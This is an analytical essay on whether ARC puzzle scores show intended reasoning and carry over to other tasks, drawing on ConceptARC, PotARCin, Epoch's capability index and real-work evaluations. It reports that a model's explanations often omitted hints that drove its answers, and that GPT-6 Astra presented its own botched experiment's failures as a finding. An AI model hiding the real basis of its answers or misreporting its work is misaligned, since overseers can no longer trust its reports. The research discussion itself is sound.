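In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles designed to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task. Each concept appears in varied settings, so a solver that has only learned a trick for one setting should fail in others.

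Mitchell's group later used the resulting 480 test items to check how models reach their answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three models to state the rule in words along with each answer. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

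In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. OpenAI's o3 stated that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest colours, sorting them by their code numbers and returning the second smallest. Its rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels and the rule has nothing to do with the middle.

| Solver | Right answers | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
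|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. People saw pictures, and their results come from the 2023 study.

The human advantage is less certain than the last column suggests. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If all of those answers came from shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. On these numbers, o3 solved at most 55% of the items with the intended rule, and people solved between 54% and 68%. Most of the unclear rules were probably badly worded, so people were probably ahead, but nobody can say by how much. The comparison also favours people because they saw pictures, which have no code numbers to mislead them. Beger and colleagues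 acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given number grids would be misled in the same way.

A few examples usually fit more than one rule, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, but it would give a different answer from the designer's rule on some other grid. A rule that fits the examples by coincidence will often fail on the test grid, so a score as high as GPT-6 Astra's 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 makes frequent reliance on such rules less likely. Such a score can't rule out shortcuts that also work on the test grid.

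Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment on ARC's own public evaluation tasks, replacing each digit with a punctuation mark. Nothing else about the puzzles changed, so a solver that reasons about shapes should have scored the same. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score, but its average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They attribute the drop to familiarity with the usual number format. Some of it could have a more mundane cause, such as how the model splits strings of punctuation into tokens.

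### Newer models and more test grids

No published study seems to have repeated this sorting of rules with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, who tested five models from earlier in the year on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Besides solving each puzzle in the normal way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

- write a program that carries out the rule
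- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 38%. Kimi K2.5 solved 63% and passed all five tests on 39%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of passing all five, at 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

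These drops look worse than they are because even a small chance of error on each test adds up over several tests, as with the four variants in *Humanity's First Exam*. To see whether the variety of tests mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with the same test repeated five times. Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and using the rule in different ways added about five percentage points to the failure rate.

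*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right and its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This figure is weak evidence of how often models contradict themselves, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a right program. It does show that many errors came from misapplying a rule that the model could find. Each test took place in a fresh session, so the model couldn't see the program it had written. It is also unclear how consistent a person would be, because there are no human results on the five tests.

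In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks for the 16 concepts, reviewed them by hand, and gave each one ten test grids. ARC tasks usually have one or two, too few to distinguish a system that has inferred the rule from one that has inferred something close to it. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks and all ten in 23%. It follows that about 36% of its right answers came from tasks it solved completely.

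Some of these failures may reflect faulty tasks, although for 69% of the tasks at least one model got all ten grids right. The number of examples also matters. A small network trained from scratch solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks with three examples per task, and in 58% with 24. The network could evidently represent many of the rules, but three examples were too few for it to learn them.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent puzzles internally. A neural network turns each puzzle into a long list of numbers, and they measured which puzzles had similar lists. In Qwen3.5-27B's middle layers, 73% of the time a puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. Chance would give 50%. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.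 This pattern would not be expected if the model relied on a set of unrelated tricks. But the researchers point out that the result is a correlation, and that they haven't shown that the model uses this information to solve puzzles.

### Failing because of poor eyesight

Low scores can mislead too. A model given pictures of grids may fail because it misreads the pictures, even if it can do the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

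When Beger and colleagues gave o3 pictures instead of numbers, its accuracy fell from 76% to 29%, but it still stated the intended rule on 40% of the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6% of the answers and 24% of the rules right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested models on a simpler task, identifying the filled cells in 15-by-15 grids of black and white squares. Claude Opus scored about 30% on a measure that penalizes both missed cells and false alarms, and adding gridlines hardly helped.

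In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate seeing from reasoning. A model first described each image in words, without seeing the others, and then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a test of working out which objects switch on a light, the weak model LLaVA-1.5 went from 22% to 82.5% when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for it. GPT-4o alone scored 93%.

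Wang and colleagues also reviewed the failures and attributed about 80% of them to perception. That figure probably overstates how much better perception would help, because they classified each failure by its earliest error, and a model that misreads a grid may also be unable to find the rule. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles. The models tested are also old by the standards of 2026.

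ARC Prize normally sends grids as text, so trouble reading images can't directly explain low official scores. But text has its own disadvantage, since two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats at each stage of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Finding the rule from pictures instead of text raised final scores by about three points, a gain small enough to be partly luck. Applying the rule to a picture instead of text lowered scores much more, from 45.5% to 25.0% for o4-mini, because it was much harder to get every cell right.

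In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) used no language. They treated each puzzle as an image to be turned into another image, and trained a network of only 18 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone, with further training on each new puzzle's examples. It solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4%, close to the 64% that people averaged in *H-ARC*. The single network solved only about 27% without techniques from image recognition, such as two-dimensional positions and training on shifted and enlarged grids.

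A network can form abstractions from images, so solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles visually doesn't rule out reasoning. When Mondorf and colleagues trained the same kind of network on their own puzzles, its internal representations grouped the puzzles by operation even more clearly than Qwen's did (86%). But the single network solved only 8% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, most of which combine several rules.

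*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC presents itself as a test of abstraction and reasoning in general but tests a visual and spatial kind of abstraction. It adds that serious inductive reasoning, as in science, nearly always involves putting hypotheses and evidence into words. If so, passing the grid puzzles supports a claim about only one kind of reasoning, even when the system solves them through the intended reasoning.

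The evidence that perception is the main obstacle in the ARC-AGI-3 games is weak. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20. The model used up 200 to 300 moves without finishing when it was given numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when it was given a picture. It needed six when it also had a description of the scene and could run code, compared with about ten for people. This was a single trial on one level. Banwait then built a contest system around software that describes each scene to the model, which scored 16.53% on the hidden games. Frieder's system scored 75.56% with the same base model, so clear scene descriptions can't be all that was missing.

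### The rules that Astra wrote down

The notes a model writes during the games are another way to see how it works. ARC Prize describes Astra's shorthand as a symbolic model of each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Another, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", lists where to click for three operations.

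One of the programs Astra wrote for the maze game with guards compared the game's predicted state with its actual state. This is close to what the designers mean by modelling.

Astra's notes are also a reason to treat grid-specific wording as weak evidence of shallow understanding. In work on ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues counted words and found that people refer to objects and shapes more often in their rules, while models refer to cells, rows and values. They took this as a sign that models rely less on the intended concepts. Astra's notes are full of coordinates and colour numbers, but Astra needs those to say where to click, and it also keeps track of a player and moving mechanisms in the same notes.

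ARC Prize chose these examples because they stood out, and didn't report how often Astra's notes were accurate or how often it won with poor ones. The notes also reveal little about the 99.9% run, in which the Provider Adapter carried over reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't read.

### How far to trust visible reasoning

Beger and colleagues found that the models' stated rules matched their answers in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the answer was right. The rules are therefore a reasonable guide to what the models were doing. The match doesn't prove that the rule produced the answer, because a model could find the answer another way and then describe a rule that fits it.

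A model's explanation can look sensible and still omit the real cause of its answer, as a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic shows. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Grid puzzles contain no such hints, but a model's explanation of its solution could also leave out the real cause.

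Notes that a model needs later are better evidence of its reasoning than an explanation it gives alongside an answer. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry a plan over to later moves only by writing it down. A tester could check directly whether Astra relied on its notes by changing a coordinate in one and seeing whether the next click moved to match. ARC Prize doesn't report such a test.

A program is better still, because anyone can run it on new inputs. *PotARCin* tested GPT-5.4's programs for 20 tasks on up to 10,000 further examples each, and every program that had passed the first check kept passing. Such a program shows that the model found the rule, or one that works just as well on that kind of grid, whatever its written reasoning looked like. If ARC's designers asked for a program along with each answer and ran it on new grids, a lucky shortcut would be much less likely to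 count as a solution.

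## Whether high scorers are capable at other tasks

Even a system that solves the puzzles by the intended reasoning may be unable to do anything else. Such a system would be a counterexample to Premise 6, that the ability behind a high score extends to other tasks. Some existing systems solve a fair share of ARC puzzles and have no other ability. Conversely, one language model settled an open problem in mathematics but did very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

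### Small solvers that only do grids

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as most large language models. The model works with the puzzle, its current answer, and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. In each of up to 16 rounds, it revises the scratch numbers several times and then revises the answer. It solved 44.6% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

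The network can solve a puzzle only after training on that puzzle's example pairs, which it uses to learn a separate label for each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave blank or random labels to a version that had scored 40%, and its score fell to zero on the same grids. They suggest that the label works like a key that retrieves a stored program for that puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to confirm this. They also found that about 11 of the 40 points came from running 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote.

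Jolicoeur-Martineau used the same design for hard Sudokus and mazes but had to train a new network for each, so the design is somewhat general but the trained networks are not. The version that did best on Sudoku, at 87.4%, solved none of the mazes.

CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It treats each puzzle as data to compress. For each one, it starts with random parameters and spends about 20 minutes adjusting them so that the network can reproduce all the visible grids from as short a description as possible. The network also produces the missing grid, which often follows the rule the examples share, since a short description has to use that rule. CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks. Because it starts from scratch on each puzzle, it carries nothing over even to other grid puzzles.

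Much of CompressARC's ability comes from its designers. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a picture by one cell. An ordinary image network they trained on the same few grids solved 0.75% of the tasks. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has substantial priors but almost no experience.

AlexNot, the program without a neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, also searches for short descriptions. Its evolutionary search repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps those that describe the grids most compactly, with hand-written pattern detectors to guide it. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task. The method also works outside grid puzzles, since they adapted it in a second version that recovers differential equations from noisy measurements, but the version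 that solves grids can't do anything else.

A large language model makes a useful comparison:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | no neural network | not given | 13.33% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek R1 can write programs, translate and answer questions about chemistry, yet it has the lowest score in both columns. The comparison probably favours the small solvers somewhat, because they were tested on the public tasks, while the language model's scores seem to come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks. This difference is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap between DeepSeek R1 and the Tiny Recursive Model.

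Partial scores on ARC therefore can't rank systems by the breadth of their abilities. These cases are weaker evidence about what a pass means, because nobody has shown that a network trained only on grid puzzles could reach the 85% pass mark. The best reported result for such a network is the 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 that Faisal mentions.

### Research mathematics and a score of 7.8%

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, but OpenAI reports that it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. The model also beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended.

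Sol's scores on the earlier ARC tests did not predict its performance on the same foundation's small games either. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Sol scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If skill at ARC puzzles extends to other tasks, these games should be among the first, because they were built from the same basic notions as the puzzles.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the test software discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, and Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled under settings that preserved it. Even with the better settings, Sol scored 38.3%, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester from the foundation's records. Slay the Spire also prints its rules on the cards, while an ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out the rules.

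Solving a famous problem is evidence that Sol had exceptional ability in one field, but it doesn't show that Sol was general. It does show that a model can score below 10% on ARC-AGI-3 and still do research-level reasoning elsewhere. Anyone who concluded from that score in July 2026 that Sol could not handle new problems would have been wrong.

### How to extract a common factor

Single cases can't show how often scores on different tests go together. For that, researchers collect the scores of many systems on many tests and look for a common factor, much as Spearman did with people. Here is an invented example with four systems and three tests:

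| System | Maths | Coding | Grid puzzles | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 | −1.40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 50 | −0.19 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0.19 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 60 | 1.40 |

Principal component analysis, a simple relative of factor analysis, can combine the three tests into one score. It first rescales each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across systems. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. Here the weights are 0.63 for maths, 0.60 for coding and 0.50 for puzzles. The last column gives each system's weighted sum, rescaled in the same way.

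A factor that explains most of the variation in a whole table, and so seems to strongly support a single general ability, can still put two systems in the wrong order on the test of interest. The factor here accounts for 97% of the variation in maths scores, 90% in coding and 61% in puzzles, or 82% overall. But it predicts puzzle scores of about 32 for B and 38 for C, when the real scores are 50 and 20.

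### What studies of language models find

Published estimates for language models are close to the invented one. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and 88 from an older set of language tests, and reported that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The models in both studies are very old.

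A more current measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It has to cope with a table that is mostly empty, because no model has taken every test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the available scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams.

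ARC-AGI-1 has a steep slope of 0.21. A model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks that has the same difficulty. ARC-AGI-1 was therefore very useful for telling models apart for a short period, but it no longer is. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166, for which the formula predicts ARC-AGI-1 scores of about 97% and 99%.

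The index doesn't seem to depend much on which tests go into it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares it with an index built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Some of that correlation is to be expected, since any two measures that rise with each generation of models will correlate.

### Whether ARC adds anything to the index

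Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3. One could check whether ARC contributes anything the other tests don't by recalculating the index without it and seeing whether predictions of other scores get worse. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, comes closest to addressing whether high scorers are capable at other tasks. It replaces the single capability scale with four. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a test of visual physics puzzles formed one scale, separate from scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-scale version predicted scores that the researchers had left out much better than a single scale did.

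This suggests that ARC measures something the other tests miss, but the finding is uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated calculations produced the same set of scales only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill. The analysis also included people, who do much better on ARC than on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. The separate puzzle scale may therefore reflect a difference between people and machines more than differences among machines. The analysis also assumes that most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-type puzzles, which the human studies of ARC don't support.

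ARC-AGI-3 scores track the general index even less closely. Astra is only 4 points above Sol on the index, but it scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8%. To fit Epoch's formula, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 0.75, more than three times that of ARC-AGI-1. Either the games are extremely sensitive to small differences in general capability, or Astra improved at something the index barely measures, such as keeping good notes. Two models are too few to determine which explanation is right, especially as both index values are estimates.

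### Why a common factor may not be one ability

In a group of schoolchildren of mixed ages, taller children know more words because older children are both taller and better read. The correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age.

Something similar could produce the common factor in AI scores. Newer models have usually had more computing power, more data and better training methods than older ones, and these can improve many skills at once even if the skills are largely unrelated. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of parameters in a model and the common factor, so size alone accounts for about a quarter of the variation. But size is only one of the things that tend to improve together.

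Developers work on all the popular benchmarks at the same time. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch asked whether this is why scores rise together, or whether skills carry over from one task to another. A company with separate teams for mathematics, coding and puzzles could produce a strong common factor in its scores without any transfer between the three.

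Shared training could also give models similar weaknesses. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different companies failed the same office task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells services to AI developers, and ambiguous instructions could also lead different models to the same error, so the figures are only modest evidence.

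The most informative experiment would be to train a model on one skill and check whether its other skills improve. The small ARC solvers are an extreme version of this experiment, since their designers raised their ARC scores to as high as 45% without producing any other skill. These solvers hardly affect the published correlations, because Epoch includes a model only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks. The correlation between ARC and other tests therefore holds for general-purpose language models, but it doesn't show that a system built only for ARC can do other tasks.

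### How top scorers do at real work

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and led the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In an earlier round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures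 as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

Astra's mistake is particularly relevant to premise 6. The ARC-AGI-3 games are supposed to test whether a player can work out how an unfamiliar system works by acting and watching what happens. Astra did this almost perfectly in the games but misread the results of its own experiment. In a game, a wrong theory soon leads to a move that fails, but a badly designed experiment can produce a plausible table of results, and the researcher can't tell from the table that the experiment needs to be redone.

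It is hard to tell from the 65% how far the models are from human performance. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier criteria. They also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps the average low, as screening did for Humanity's Last Exam. People's first drafts often need revision too, so a fair comparison would score new employees' first drafts by the same criteria.

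The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of tasks. It measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, at least as well as the professional who did the original job. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 managed 8.3%, partly because the software around the models had improved. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, then a record, so AI agents were getting better at real work while making almost no progress on the benchmark's games.

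In September, GPT-6 Astra made a much larger gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 than on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use. The OSWorld improvement was still useful. OpenAI reports 65.7% for Sol and 72.6% for Astra, which also needed about half the time per task.

High ARC scorers tend to rank high on other tests too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it poor at software engineering. Lee found a similar but milder pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on an index of mathematics tests but trailed Fable 5.1 on an index of programming tests. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". These verdicts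 may not conflict, since a model can be a capable engineer without being the best available, but the newsletter relied on its own team's impressions.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives a more favourable overall judgement than Epoch. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His definition excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. He still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, though he writes that simple errors are no longer the main reason.

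The evidence fits a weak form of premise 6. Among general-purpose language models, the best on ARC are usually among the best at professional tasks. But a nearly perfect ARC score doesn't mean a model's work is good enough to use unchecked, and performance on ARC and on professional tasks doesn't necessarily improve at the same time.

### ARC's record as an early signal

ARC Prize makes a stronger claim about its first two tests in *ARC-AGI-3*, where it says their main achievement was signalling and measuring the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025. If so, a high ARC score would deserve attention even if no one could fully explain what it measures, because it would be an early sign of abilities that soon appear on other tasks.

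The case that high scorers are capable at other tasks is strongest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for years while language models grew enormously and improved on most other tests, then rose sharply with o3. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The test evidently measured something that scale alone had not provided.

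Chollet also recognized the change immediately, saying on the day o3 was announced that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was not speaking in hindsight, but he was not predicting the change either, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months earlier. When ARC Prize tested o1-preview at the time, it scored 21% on the public evaluation tasks, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason in this way. The change therefore showed up in the test scores only with a later, stronger reasoning model.

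*ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of its time to identify the change precisely. This claim is doubtful because o3 also raised the best FrontierMath score from 2.0% to 25.2%.

The claim about coding agents has less support. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 together with Claude 3.7, which scored 0.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Developers were using coding agents for months before scores on that test began to climb. The foundation could reply that the agents became reliable enough for wide use only in late 2025, when the scores rose. In that case, programming tests were a more direct way to see the agents improve.

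ARC Prize and its founders have also published expectations with dates, and some can now be checked:

| When | Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A system that solves ARC will at least fix the inconsistency that stops people trusting AI | Systems pass, but the best models are still inconsistent on simple questions |
| December 2024 | o3 may score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released version scored 3.0% at its medium setting |
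| January 2026 | For the grid puzzles, reaching 85% is mainly an engineering problem, while doing so efficiently needs new science | Four contest teams passed 85% on a budget of about 42 cents per task |
| Before March 2026 | AI will need many more moves than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games | Wrong for the leading models |

The first half of the January entry, from Chollet and colleagues, looks right, but the second half looks doubtful because the contest submissions that other teams have described relied on better open models and a lot of engineering. The winner's method is not public. ARC Prize itself reported that the last expectation had not been met.

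Only the first of the four concerns anything outside the ARC tests, and it was wrong. Chollet and colleagues made another broad claim in January 2026, that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Six months later OpenAI credited Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. Whether that result contradicts the claim depends entirely on what "paradigm-shifting" means, so the claim is not much use for judging a test.

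To show that ARC predicts abilities outside the test, the foundation would have to name an outcome and a date in advance and keep a public list of its correct and incorrect predictions. Those predictions would also have to be more accurate than simpler forecasts. For example, someone could predict each model's Remote Labor Index score from its release date and ECI, then check whether adding its ARC-AGI-3 score makes the predictions more accurate for models released later. If it does, ARC provides information that the other measures lack. A dozen or so models with all these scores might be enough for a rough answer, if the testers ran them all with the same harness.
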